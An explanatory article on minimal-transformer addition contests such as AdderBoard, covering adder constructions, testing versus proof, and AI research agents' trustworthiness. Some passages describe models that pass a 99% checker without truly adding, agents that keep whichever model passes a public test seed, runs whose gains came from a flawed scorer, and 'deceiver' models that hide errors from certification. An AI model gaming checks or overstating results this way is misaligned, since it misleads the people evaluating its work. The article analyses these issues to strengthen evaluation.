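# Minimal-model competitions as a test of AI research agents

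## Ten-digit addition, very small transformers and research agents

A minimal-model competition is a contest to build the smallest model that does a precisely defined task. The best known is AdderBoard, a public leaderboard that began in February 2026. Entrants must use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, to add two whole numbers of up to ten digits. The entry with the fewest parameters ranks first. Parameters are the stored numbers that help determine a model's behaviour. Entrants include both people and research agents, which are language models with tools that plan, write code, run experiments and report results with little or no human help. Because a program can check an adder, these contests may also help measure how far such agents' reports can be trusted.

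### Carries

Column addition works from right to left. In 57 + 45, the units add up to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens add up to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1, which becomes the first digit of 102. Each column needs only its two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1.

A column whose two digits sum to 10 or more always sends a carry to the next column, and one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does. A column that sums to exactly 9 is harder because it sends a carry only if it receives one. The tens column of 57 + 45 sums to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units column; 57 + 45 is 102, whereas 57 + 42 is only 99. A carry chain is a run of columns through which one carry passes, and 9,999,999,999 + 1 has the longest chain possible with ten digits.

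Long carry chains are rare in random numbers. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so each further column makes a chain ten times less likely. A carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine other columns occurs in fewer than one random pair in two billion.

### How a transformer adds

A transformer works on tokens, the pieces that a program cuts the input into. In most adders, each digit is one token, and so are the plus and equals signs, so "57+45=" is six tokens long. An embedding then turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Large language models use thousands of numbers per token, but an adder can work with two. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a model in which the ten digits are evenly spaced along an arc of a circle, so three parameters (a radius, a starting angle and a step) determine all ten embeddings.

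In 57 + 45, one 5 is worth fifty and the other is worth five, but the embedding gives both the same vector. A positional encoding adds information about place. Many adders use a wave that repeats along the sequence. With a period of three tokens, the tens digits (5 and 4) get the same angle, and the units digits (7 and 5) share another. Two ten-digit numbers with a plus sign between them need a period of eleven.

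Attention moves information between positions. At the point where the next digit is due, the model computes a vector called a query, and every position so far supplies a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight of position j is

a_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m)

and the output is the weighted average Σ_j a_j v_j. The weights always add up to 1. If the query matches the two units digits, the 7 and the 5 get half the weight each and the output is 6, which is their average and not their sum. Some later step has to make up the factor of two. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a first-hand account of an adder whose author set the weights by hand, spends a good deal of its length on this gap between means and sums.

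The feedforward layer comes next. It works on each position separately and can apply the threshold at ten. Many such layers use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If s is the sum of a column, then ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more, so two units are enough to detect a carry. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, arrives at the same two units and adds three more to turn the column sum into the digit to be written.

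Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score. The decoding program picks the token with the highest score, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The model is autoregressive because it takes its own output as input.

To answer "57+45=", the model should produce 1, then 0, then 2, but even the first digit depends on the units column. One remedy is to write the answer backwards. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that accuracy in the normal order levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000 training examples, and that reversing the output raised it significantly. The model can also use the digits it has already written. After it writes 2 and 0, it can tell that a carry came into the tens column, because 5 and 4 sum to 9 but the digit written is 0, and so a carry must also go out.

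### The AdderBoard task

The board grew out of a trial in which its maintainer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, gave the same prompt to two commercial coding agents. Claude Code produced an adder with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Entries must add two integers from 0 to 9,999,999,999, and they qualify if they get at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs right. The checker, the program that decides whether a submission is valid, draws those pairs using a fixed random seed. It also tests ten edge cases, including boundary values and the longest carry chains.

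The model must contain at least one self-attention layer and must generate its answer one token at a time. The decoding code must be generic, meaning that someone should be able to use the same code for a different task by loading different weights. This rules out Python code that pairs up the digits or passes a carry from one step to the next, because the code would then be doing the addition instead of the model. Entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits, as long as it stays fixed and does not encode the answer.

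The board ranks models by their number of unique parameters, so a value that a model uses in three places counts once. Fixed positional encodings don't count, and entrants disagree about what else should be exempt. There are separate tables for trained models, whose weights a general learning algorithm has to find from data, and hand-coded models, whose weights a person or an agent sets by analysis. In one version of the board, the top hand-coded model has 10 parameters and the top trained model has 62.

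The investment firm Paradigm runs a very similar contest. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, entrants submit a single Python file containing the model and its encoding, the organisers' own code runs the generation loop, and automatic checks are meant to screen out lookup tables and other shortcuts. The contest also requires 99% accuracy, which Paradigm counts as 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010.

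A model can meet that threshold without really adding. Liu sketched one that uses only three columns at a time, put its accuracy at 99.5%, and admitted that this was "somewhat hacking the 99% target". The figure looks right for a single answer digit but too high for a whole sum. If the model treats any carry from outside its window as zero, a three-column window gets about 3.6% of random ten-digit pairs wrong, so it would fail. A four-column window gets only about 0.3% wrong, so it would pass despite getting every long carry chain wrong. Anyone who reads the individual results can detect such a model from the edge cases, but these are only ten of the 10,010 cases and barely change the percentage.

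### What a research agent does in such a contest

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually full account of an agent working on this task. Each attempt is a fresh run of a language model with a command line, a file system and up to about an hour to work. The agent reads the task notes and, where there is one, an earlier solution to improve on. The system picks that solution at random, favoring ones that score well and that few runs have built on. The agent decides how to search, writes and runs the code, and submits a solution with a lab notebook. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, scores the solution. In one run, which took 8 minutes and cost $1.05, an agent designed a 5-parameter adder from the rules alone, and the adder passed all 10,010 tests.

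Only 39 of the 104 recorded runs across the fourteen problems in Ganesan's main campaign beat the solution they started from, and 8 of those owed some or all of their gain to a flawed scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Ganesan also guided the work by choosing the problems, writing the task notes and updating them between sessions with measurements from earlier runs. The results come from one operator and one model, without repeated runs under the same conditions, so they show what an agent can do but are much weaker evidence of how often it will do it.

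Even so, people who evaluate agents have good reasons to like a problem of this sort. The answer can be checked objectively. Carlsmith, in *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, contrasts this with an earlier project that trained a small model on Shakespeare, where the only test was whether the output read plausibly. Trials are also quick. Zarechnev trained a 57-parameter adder in about five minutes on a single graphics processor. Papailiopoulos, whom Willison (2026) quotes, values the speed for his own research because he can now find out whether a question is worth pursuing without first asking a student to run something. Wrong sums can also help identify the fault behind them, for instance when a model fails only on carry chains beyond a certain length. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of multiplication, recommends arithmetic as a testbed because its answers are verifiable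 and its failures are diagnostic.

### Five kinds of claim

An agent that submits a small adder can claim that a model of this size can do the task, that no smaller model can, that training reliably produces it, that it works by a particular mechanism, or that the finding holds for other tasks. These claims need very different evidence, and a perfect score from the checker directly supports only the first.

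An existence claim is the easiest to establish, since one valid example proves it. Checking the example means running the model, counting its parameters and confirming that it obeys the rules. A test on 10,000 random pairs can strongly support the claim that a model correctly adds at least 99% of random pairs. There are 10^20 possible pairs, far too many to try one by one, so the claim that it correctly adds every pair needs a proof that some smaller set of cases covers them all.

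Proving a lower bound on model size means showing that every smaller model the rules allow would fail, which no single example can do. Such proofs exist for simpler devices such as logic circuits. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (2025) cites 5n − 3 gates as the provable minimum for adding two n-bit numbers, or 47 gates for ten bits. Zarechnev lists the corresponding bound for trained transformers as an open question, yet in the same write-up calls 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor", based on three hand-coded models of about that size. Those models show only that the minimum is at most about 40, and AdderBoard lists hand-coded adders with 20, 12 and 10 parameters.

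The way to test whether training finds a model reliably is to repeat it with different random seeds and report how many runs succeed. Carlsmith warns that the point at which a small model suddenly learns addition can vary widely between seeds, and that some runs never reach it. Zarechnev reports that a change in the training data raised the success rate from about one seed in ten to three out of three. That is encouraging, but three successes in three tries are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as low as 37%. A hand-coded model doesn't show whether training can find the same design, and *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* expresses doubt that training could feasibly find its hand-coded design at all.

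Testing a claim about how a model works requires disabling the part that supposedly does a job and checking whether that job, and little else, fails. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) did this with a small model that adds five-digit numbers. Disabling all the attention heads at one step usually made only the next answer digit wrong, and this failure was more than six times as common as any other. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) located the neurons that perform the carry in two-layer models, but found only "suggestive evidence" of the same arrangement in three large language models. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set a stricter standard that requires both the algorithm and its implementation to be verified, including in rare edge cases.

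Without such work, an explanation of how an adder computes its sums is a guess, even when the adder makes no errors. *MicroAdder*, which names Claude as a co-author, first says that a one-layer model cannot pass carries along through its earlier outputs, but later says that the 57-parameter model does this.

Showing that a finding holds for other tasks requires testing it on tasks that were not used to produce it. Carlsmith trained one model on sums in several number bases and then tested it on a base that was not in its training data. The column sum transferred to the new base, but the threshold for carrying did not. Multiplication differs from the training task even more than a new base does, because its carries can be much larger than 1. Similarly, an agent's good record on adders is evidence about how well it does research without an exact checker only if someone compares its performance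 on the two. Findings may not even hold across model sizes on the same task. Zarechnev's trained adders failed at 170 parameters when all their normalization steps, which rescale the vectors between layers, had to share one set of weights, but the same constraint worked at 74 parameters.

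## What testing, enumeration and proof can establish about a small model

A computer can't practically test an adder on every pair of ten-digit numbers, because there are 10^20 pairs. At a billion pairs a second, the test would take about 3,200 years. Real adders run far more slowly. Ganesan reports about 30 seconds for 10,000 additions with the 5-parameter adder on one processor thread. At that speed, the full set would take more than nine billion years.

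### Tasks small enough to check completely

Some similar tasks have few enough inputs to test them all. Addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. Four-digit addition has 10^8 pairs, and testing them all would take three and a half days at the speed of Ganesan's single thread and much less on hardware that runs many sums in parallel. Quirke and colleagues give five-digit addition, which has ten billion pairs, as an example of a task where exhaustive testing may be infeasible. For a very small model, feasibility depends on the hardware. At a million sums a second, the test would take just under three hours. But each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so ten-digit addition has 10^20, which is too many to test on any hardware.

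A theorem can sometimes reduce the number of inputs that need testing. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values on two wires and puts the smaller on the first and the larger on the second. With 31 inputs, there are about 8 × 10^33 possible orders to sort. But by the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every input, so it is enough to test those 2^31 sequences, about 2.1 billion.

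This is because a comparator responds only to order. If a network wrongly puts a 7 ahead of a 4, it will make the same mistake when every input greater than 4 is replaced with a 1 and every other input with a 0. The comparators route the values as before, except where two values are now equal and their order doesn't matter, so a 1 comes out ahead of a 0. Any network that fails on ordinary numbers therefore also fails on some input of 0s and 1s. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent wrote a program that checks all 2^31 such inputs in about 15 seconds. The same run produced a network that failed on only one of them. A test of 10,000 inputs chosen at random would have about a 1 in 215,000 chance of catching that failure.

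The shortcut works because we know what a comparator does. Transformers don't automatically come with an equivalent theorem, so most people test a sample of inputs instead.

### What a clean random test shows

If an adder gets a fraction p of all pairs wrong, the chance that it gets n random pairs all right is (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. If an adder gets 10,000 random pairs all right, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Across all 10^20 pairs, that still allows up to about 3 × 10^16 wrong sums. Zarechnev describes the 57-parameter adder as performing "perfect" addition because it got 10,010 out of 10,010 answers right, but such a score supports only this bound.

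The bound is roughly 3/n, so testing ten times as many pairs makes it only ten times tighter. To get the number of possible wrong sums below one, a tester would need 3 × 10^20 random pairs, which is more work than checking every pair once.

The contest does not require a model to get every test sum right. Two trained entries on the board that Papailiopoulos maintains qualified with 99.03% and 99.04%. With 10,000 pairs, the sampling error on each score is about 0.2 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy of either model could be slightly under 99%. Each model probably gets around 10^18 sums wrong. Paradigm's pass mark, 9,900 out of 10,010, is 98.9%.

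All these figures assume that the test pairs had no influence on the model. AdderBoard's random seed is public (it is 2025), so anyone can generate the pairs in advance. Training on them would be cheating, but an agent can spoil the test more innocently by building many versions and keeping whichever one passes. Suppose an agent makes 100 adders, each with an error rate of 5 in 10,000, and their errors fall on different pairs. Each adder has a 0.7% chance of a clean pass, but the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. Drawing new pairs after the model is final restores the bound. Ganesan did something close to this by scoring the 5-parameter adder with a seed that the agent could not see.

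### Carry chains and adders with a short view

Even a properly random test is weak against faults that sit in rare inputs, and addition has an obvious supply of those. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to exactly 9, and 45 sum to 8 or less. In random numbers, then, a column starts a carry with probability 0.45, passes one on with probability 0.1 and stops one with probability 0.45. Write c_k for the probability that a carry comes out of the k-th column from the right. Then

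c_k = 0.45 + 0.1 × c_(k−1), with c_0 = 0

which gives c_k = (1 − 10^(−k)) / 2. Away from the right-hand end, whether a carry arrives is close to a coin toss. Where it came from is much more predictable, since about nine carries in ten started in the column immediately to the right.

An adder can exploit this by working out the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right, and treating the carry as 0 when each of those columns sums to 9. It gives a wrong answer exactly when a column that starts a carry is followed on its left by three columns that each sum to 9. This pattern has probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00045 and can begin in any of the seven rightmost columns, so the chance that it occurs somewhere is about 7 × 0.00045, or 0.315%. (Two such patterns can occur in one sum, but allowing for this changes the result by only about one in a million.) The adder scores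 about 99.7% and qualifies.

The window that Liu sketched spans three columns including the one being written, so it looks back only two. The pattern is then ten times as likely and can begin in eight places, which gives an error rate of 3.6% and a failing score of about 96.4%.

The same calculation works for other lengths.

| Columns looked back | Random sums correct | Expected errors in 10,000 | Chance of a clean pass on 10,000 |
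|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 3,514 | practically none |
| 2 | 96.4% | 357 | practically none |
| 3 | 99.69% | 31 | practically none |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 6 | 99.9998% | 0.02 | 98% |

An adder that looks back only five columns would get a perfect score on the random pairs four times out of five, but it would get about 2 × 10^15 sums wrong. Testing one deliberately chosen sum, 9,999,999,999 + 1, would reveal the flaw.

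Quirke and colleagues require much higher accuracy before they call a model known-good, with at most one wrong prediction in a million. An adder that looks back seven columns would meet that standard too, since it errs about once in seven million sums. Presumably that is why they also require tests of every kind of edge case and an understanding of the algorithm. Their example of a rare case is 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through all five columns, and they put its frequency at 0.002%. The probabilities above give 0.0045% for any carry that starts in the units and passes through the other four columns. At either frequency, a random test of 10,000 pairs would probably contain no such case.

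Short views also occur in trained models. The one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* computes a typical answer digit from three columns, its own and the two to its right. If nothing else affects the digit, such a model should get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports similar behaviour in general-purpose language models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. These models write the leading digit first, so they have to anticipate carries from the right. Interventions on their internal components supported the view that they look just one digit ahead. An adder that looked one digit ahead when adding ten-digit numbers would have the 65% accuracy in the first row of the table.

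A better test would use one pair of numbers for each carry pattern. Each column starts a carry, passes it on or stops it, so ten columns have 3^10 = 59,049 patterns. This test would catch every adder in the table. It would not catch an adder that fails on a particular combination of digits, such as a 3 over a 7 in the fourth column, so a tester has to know what sort of fault to look for to choose test cases well.

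### A fault that nobody was looking for

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, give an example of an unexpected fault in a Transformer Program, a transformer whose architecture is so restricted that software can convert the trained model into readable Python. In their histogram task, the program labels each item in a short list with the number of times it appears. One program got every answer right on its sampled test set, but when the input was seven copies of the number 4, it answered six in every position instead of seven.

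The cause was visible in its Python code, which counted to seven correctly but had a list of possible answers that stopped at six, because no training example had seven as its answer.

Histogram's inputs are lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols. There are 335,922 of them, few enough to test every one, and Lee and colleagues did so on a second model with the same configuration. It failed on all six lists of seven identical items and on 36 of the 216 lists in which some item appears exactly six times, for a total of 42 errors. The missing label explains only the errors on lists of seven identical items, since six was already one of the available answers. A test of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would have missed all 42 errors more than a quarter of the time. The researchers then added training examples with larger counts and retrained the model with five random seeds,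 and all five versions answered every input correctly. This is as good as a proof for lists of up to seven items, but it is no evidence about lists of eight.

The same repair did not work for sorting short lists. Adding more examples with large counts increased the total number of failures. Lee and colleagues did about 30 exploratory retraining runs, and only one produced a model that passed the exhaustive check.

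Their best addition program, which handles one- and two-digit numbers, got 94% of output symbols right but only 76% of complete answers. One of its mistakes was 19 + 22 = 31, the answer you get if you drop the carry. AdderBoard avoids confusing these two measures of accuracy because it gives credit only for whole sums.

Lee and colleagues also used a solver, a program that translates the model and the task into logical constraints and searches for an input that violates them. On a harder version of the histogram task, a query for one input length took about 100 minutes. For inputs one item longer, the solver had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the model on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. When a solver finds no violation, the result is reliable only if the constraints describe the model accurately, which somebody has to check separately.

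### From 10^20 sums to 200 cases

Ten-digit addition has too many inputs to check by brute force, but a proof can use its structure. If the digit a model writes in each column and the carry it passes on depend only on that column's two digits and the incoming carry, there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations to check. For each combination of digits a and b and incoming carry c, the proof must show that the model writes the last digit of a + b + c and passes on a carry exactly when a + b + c is 10 or more.

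These 200 checks cover every possible sum. The carry into the units column is always 0, so it is correct. Whenever the carry into a column is correct, the checks guarantee the correct digit and the correct carry into the next column. Applying this argument to each of the ten columns in turn covers the whole number. If the model treats the columns differently, the tester has to repeat the checks for each column, for a total of 2,000.

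An autoregressive adder usually complicates this slightly, because it has to recompute the carry from the previous column's digits and the answer digit it has already written there. The cases to check then cover two columns and the carry into the earlier one, which makes 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000. A computer can easily check either number of cases. The 5-parameter adder has this structure, although Ganesan reports testing it only on samples.

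The hard part is justifying the words "depends only on". Softmax attention never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, so every digit in the input has some influence on every output. The proof needs a bound on that influence. Suppose that two digits should receive all the attention, that their scores are equal, and that each of the other N positions scores lower by at least Δ. Then the other positions together hold a share of the weight of at most

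(N / 2) × e^(−Δ)

When an adder writes its last digit, there are about 30 other positions. If Δ is 10, they get at most 0.0007 of the attention weight. Digits go up to 9, so these positions can shift the average that attention computes by at most 0.006. The average of two digits moves in steps of 0.5, so an error below 0.25 can't make one column sum look like another. If Δ is only 3, the other positions could hold as much as 43% of the weight, and the argument fails.

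A full proof has to carry such bounds through every later step of the model, including the final choice of the highest-scoring digit. It also has to account for rounding, because computers store and calculate numbers with limited precision, and some hand-coded entries on AdderBoard specify 64-bit arithmetic. This is manageable for a hand-coded adder with a dozen parameters whose designer knows what each one does. For a trained model, somebody first has to find out which positions matter, and the gaps may be too small for the bound to work.

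Attempting this proof would also show the flaw in every adder in the table above. An adder that looks back three columns can give different answer digits in a column for two inputs that have the same digits and the same true carry there. The assumption behind the 200 cases is therefore false for such a model, however well it scores.

### Why lower bounds are harder

So far, this section has considered one fixed model across varying inputs. Proving a lower bound on model size instead requires ruling out every smaller model.

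If a small model has a fixed architecture and low-precision weights, a computer can test every possible setting of those weights. Four weights of 8 bits each have 2^32 settings, about 4.3 billion. Most settings fail on the first sum or two, so each takes little time to reject, and a search at a million settings a second would take little more than an hour. At 16 bits there are 2^64 settings, which would take nearly 600 years even at a billion a second. At 32 bits, the ordinary precision for neural networks, there are 2^128 settings, which would take about 10^22 years at the same speed.

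That still covers only one architecture. An entrant can change how the weights connect, which weights share a value, how the digits become vectors and the order of the functions, and AdderBoard explicitly invites such variations. There is no list of all permitted architectures to work through. A lower bound for the contest isn't a definite mathematical statement until somebody defines exactly what counts as a permitted model.

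Counting settings does, however, partly solve the problem with public test pairs. If an architecture with four 8-bit weights is fixed before anyone looks at the pairs, the chance that any of its 2^32 models has an error rate above p and still passes is at most 2^32 × (1 − p)^10,000. This bound drops to 5% when p is about 0.25%. So even if an agent searches every setting and picks one because it passed, the chosen model's error rate is probably below 0.25%. With 62 weights of 32 bits, the same reasoning shows only that the error rate is probably below 13%.

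A real lower bound needs an argument that rules out infinitely many models at once. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) gives one for circuits of threshold gates that check addition. A threshold gate computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Given binary numbers A and B and a proposed answer Z, the circuit must accept exactly when Z = A + B.

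Two gates can check whether Z = A + B. Let D = Z − A − B. The first gate outputs 1 if D is at least 1, and otherwise 0. The second gate subtracts a very large multiple of that output from D and accepts if the result is at least 0. The result is negative if D is negative, and also if D is positive because of the subtraction, so the second gate accepts only when D = 0.

A single threshold gate can't do this task. Suppose every input bit is 0 except the lowest bits of B and Z, which can vary. The gate has to accept when these two bits are equal and reject when they differ. Call their weights u and v and the threshold h. Accepting (0,0) and (1,1) requires 0 ≥ h and u + v ≥ h, which together give u + v ≥ 2h. Rejecting (1,0) and (0,1) requires u < h and v < h, which give u + v < 2h. These results contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, including those that no search could reach.

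This works because the circuit class is simple and completely specified. Even then, the smallest known circuit is often larger than the best proved lower bound. For sorting networks on 31 inputs, the smallest known network has 180 comparators, and the best proved lower bound is 141. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' hand-written addition program uses n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers, but they say this does not show that n + 2 layers are necessary.

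### One extra gate

The main result of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis is about how many test inputs we need to be sure that a model is right on every input, if we can see only its answers and choose the test inputs as well as possible.

The number of tests needed to show that a model is correct depends on what else the model might be. Suppose we have a class of models and a target function that at least one of them computes. A certificate is a set of inputs, with their correct answers, such that any model in the class that gets them all right is right on every input. The number of tests we need is the size of the smallest certificate.

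The number of tests needed can be enormous. Any t of the input bits divide the inputs into 2^t blocks, one for each pattern those bits can take. Suppose that for every block the class contains a model that is correct everywhere outside the block and wrong somewhere inside it. The paper calls such a model a deceiver. Each test input lies in only one block, so it can expose at most one deceiver, and exposing them all takes at least 2^t tests.

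Building a deceiver takes only one extra gate in a threshold circuit of two or more layers. To detect the pattern 1, 0, 1 in three input bits, for instance, the extra gate computes x1 − x2 + x3 and fires if the result is at least 2, which happens only for that pattern. Its output goes to the circuit's final gate with a weight larger than all the others combined, so it determines the answer inside the block and has no effect outside. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis conclude that if some circuit with s gates computes the target, certifying the target against all circuits with s + 1 gates takes at least 2^t examples. The value of t can be as large as the number of input bits, in which case each block is a single input and certification requires checking every input.

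They also show that allowing one more gate can make an easily certified target hard to certify. One example is the function that accepts a string of n bits if exactly one bit is 1 or all bits are 1. Its smallest certificate against all circuits with two gates has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples, which is 497 for 30 bits. Against circuits with three gates, the certificate for 30 bits must include all 2^30 possible inputs, more than a billion.

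For transformers, this takes one more attention head in the last layer and six more coordinates in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer at each position. Four of these coordinates record whether the bit at a position matches the pattern, fails to match it or doesn't belong to it. The model in the theorem uses hard attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring positions. The new head gives mismatches the highest score, so if there are any, it attends only to them and produces a 0. If every bit matches, it produces a 1. The other two coordinates carry this result to the output, where it overrides what the rest of the model has computed.

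Tolerating errors helps only if we tolerate many of them. If we allow a fixed share of wrong answers, such as 1%, a certificate of moderate size exists, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models in the class. That number becomes exponential again if we allow only a modest absolute number of wrong answers. This fits the sampling figures above, where the 99% rule is easy to check because it permits up to 10^18 mistakes.

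Judging by the construction, I think this result is less worrying for a 10-parameter adder than the phrase "one extra gate" suggests, if we count parameters. The extra gate needs a weight for every bit in its pattern. The six extra coordinates need their own entries for each position and bit value, which adds 12 numbers per position. A model can't hide one of 2^t patterns without storing about t bits. Four 8-bit weights can produce at most 2^32 functions, and one well-chosen input per function is enough to separate it from the target, so a certificate for that class never needs more than about 4.3 billion examples. The theorem also concerns tests that use only inputs and outputs. AdderBoard entries come with their code and weights, and the 200-case proof depends on being able to read them.

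### How often trained models hide errors

A theorem about which models a class contains doesn't show whether training ever produces them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained transformers to recognise correct binary sums of 8, 10 and 12 bits, with 150 models for each size. Each was an ordinary small model with four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, the models received the correct column sums and carries as well as the final answers, far more help than most models get.

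To pass the acceptance test, a model had to accept the correct sum and reject every version of it with one bit flipped, for up to 20,000 pairs from the training data and up to 20,000 from a separate validation set. If it made a single error, training continued. The researchers then ran every accepted model on a quarter of all possible pairs, which they had kept out of training.

| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Accepted models with errors (of 150) | Median errors among those |
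|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 12 bits, 29% of the models that had passed the acceptance test without error gave a wrong answer on at least one pair. A typical one erred about once in 3.8 million examples, so it would meet even the one-in-a-million standard. Part of the rise from 8 to 12 bits must come from the test itself, because the 20,000 training pairs in it are almost a third of all pairs at 8 bits but only about a tenth of a percent at 12.

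The faulty models also tended to fail on different examples. At 10 bits, no two of the ten shared an error, so a tester who already knows where the errors are needs only ten examples, one per model, to expose them all. A tester who draws examples at random needs 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 to have a 95% chance of catching all ten, mainly because at least one model made only a single error.

The number of faulty models impresses me more than the lack of overlap between their errors. Together the ten models made 72 errors in more than three million examples, and errors scattered at random would almost never coincide. The 12-bit figure is more telling, because 40 examples are enough to expose all 44 models, so some errors do coincide. Random scatter would produce even one coincidence only about one time in twenty, so apparently some sums are hard for more than one model.

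That suggests a tester could do better by targeting the cases where errors are most likely. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tried this with a smaller pool containing only the correct sums and the versions with one of the three highest output bits flipped. At 10 bits, this pool is a third of the full set and contains 90% of the places where errors occurred. At 12 bits, it contains 80%. One of the 12-bit models had no errors in the pool, so testing only the pool could not have revealed that model's errors.

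## Adders built by hand: what a construction proves

When an AdderBoard entrant named Litzenberger read that Claude and Codex could produce very small adders, he guessed that he could build one with 100 parameters or fewer by choosing the weights himself. His model has 36. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains its surprising method, which computes the sum as one large number and then writes out the digits from left to right, without using columns or carries.

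### A running total in 36 parameters

To turn a row of digits into a number, the model has to multiply each digit by its place value. Litzenberger gets the place values from ALiBi, a standard positional scheme that lowers an attention score by a fixed amount, called the slope, for each token of distance. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a slope of log 10 divides the weight by ten for each token. The first digit after the start marker gives the marker a weight proportional to 0.1, the next digit 0.01, and so on. The plus and equals signs act as new markers, which restart the sequence for the second number and for the answer.

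Ordinary attention would spoil this, because its weights must add up to 1 and so each one depends on all the others. Litzenberger uses a variant called Softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

a_j = exp(x_j) / (1 + Σ_m exp(x_m))

This alone isn't accurate enough. If the scores start near 0, a marker one step back gets 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, when it should get 0.1. Litzenberger therefore adds a bias of −30 to the scores. The exponentials shrink to about 10^−13, so the denominator is effectively 1 and each weight is almost exactly a tenth of the one before.

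The second layer averages the digits, now multiplied by their place values, over all N positions so far. This gives the total divided by N, and a transformer has no easy way to multiply by N. But attention can produce 1/N by spreading its weight evenly over the positions when one has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. The model uses this to divide the candidate digits by N too, so it can compare them with the average.

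The model subtracts the digits it has already written, so the running total is always the amount still to be written. For 57 + 45, it starts with 102. In the hundreds place that is 1.02, and the model picks the digit d for which d + 0.5 is closest. The closest value is 1.5, so it writes 1. That leaves 2, which is 0.2 in the tens place, so it writes 0. In the units place the remainder is exactly 2, equally far from 1.5 and 2.5. Litzenberger notes that the last digit has to be rounded up. The same tie occurs earlier in a sum like 150 + 50, where only zeros follow the 2. Adding 0.5 to the total would break both ties.

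The comments in the *TinyAdder* code describe two layers. The first has five attention heads, only two of them active. The second has one head with uniform attention and a V-shaped error function, which two ReLU units can compute because |e| = ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e). The negative of this error is the score for each digit.

Avoiding carries requires high precision, because a long carry chain, the classic hard case for a column adder, becomes a very small difference between two large numbers. To write the leading digit correctly, the model has to distinguish 9,999,999,999 from 10,000,000,000. Ordinary 32-bit numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, so the last three digits would be lost. Litzenberger uses 64-bit numbers, which are about two millionths apart at that size.

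He also wanted the model to be plausible enough that someone who opened its file should recognise a transformer. He therefore dropped an earlier idea that applied a rotary positional code to the attention values, which as far as he knows nobody does in practice. The figure of 36 leaves out identity mappings, and counting every non-zero entry of the weight matrices gives 95.

### From 36 parameters to 10

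The smaller adders on the board go back to columns. Their parts are easiest to see in a much larger one. N8python, in *MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, gives every weight of a two-layer model built on the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open language models. The program writes both numbers backwards, with zeros around them:

0, a reversed, 0, 0, b reversed, 0

With this layout, the two digits the model needs next are always 22 and 10 tokens before the latest token, and the previous column's digits are 23 and 11 tokens before it. A rotary positional code (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends only on the distance between them. N8python sets four heads to those four distances. Each head picks out a single digit, so adding the outputs of two heads gives a sum and avoids the problem with averages.

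Arch222, in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, describes a similar arrangement with four heads in a single layer. Despite the title, the coding agent Codex wrote all of it.

The job needs fewer than four heads. With a repeating positional code, one head can read both digits of a column, though it gets only their average. Papailiopoulos's board lists a code with period 11 for the 50- and 66-parameter entries. The entries with 27, 20, 12 and 10 parameters each have one head and a rotary code with period 19.

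The next saving is in how the model represents digits. N8python's model uses 100 of its 343 numbers for two tables, one that turns digits into vectors and one that scores the possible answers. Both can be replaced by a curve. Suppose the model has computed that the answer should be x, and it gives digit k the score

2kx − k² = x² − (x − k)²

The digit k closest to x gets the highest score. With x = 6, for example, digits 5, 6 and 7 score 35, 36 and 35. The score depends on k only through the pair (k, k²), a point on a parabola, so a short formula can replace the table and also embed the input digits. The board lists this kind of shared parabola for the 28- and 20-parameter entries.

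Designers then look for other weights that can share a value. The 27-parameter entry uses the same weights for queries and keys, and it reuses attention weights in the feedforward layer. The step from 12 parameters to 10, by the same entrant, came from an algebraic identity that let two gates share weights and from merging the numbers that handle the carry.

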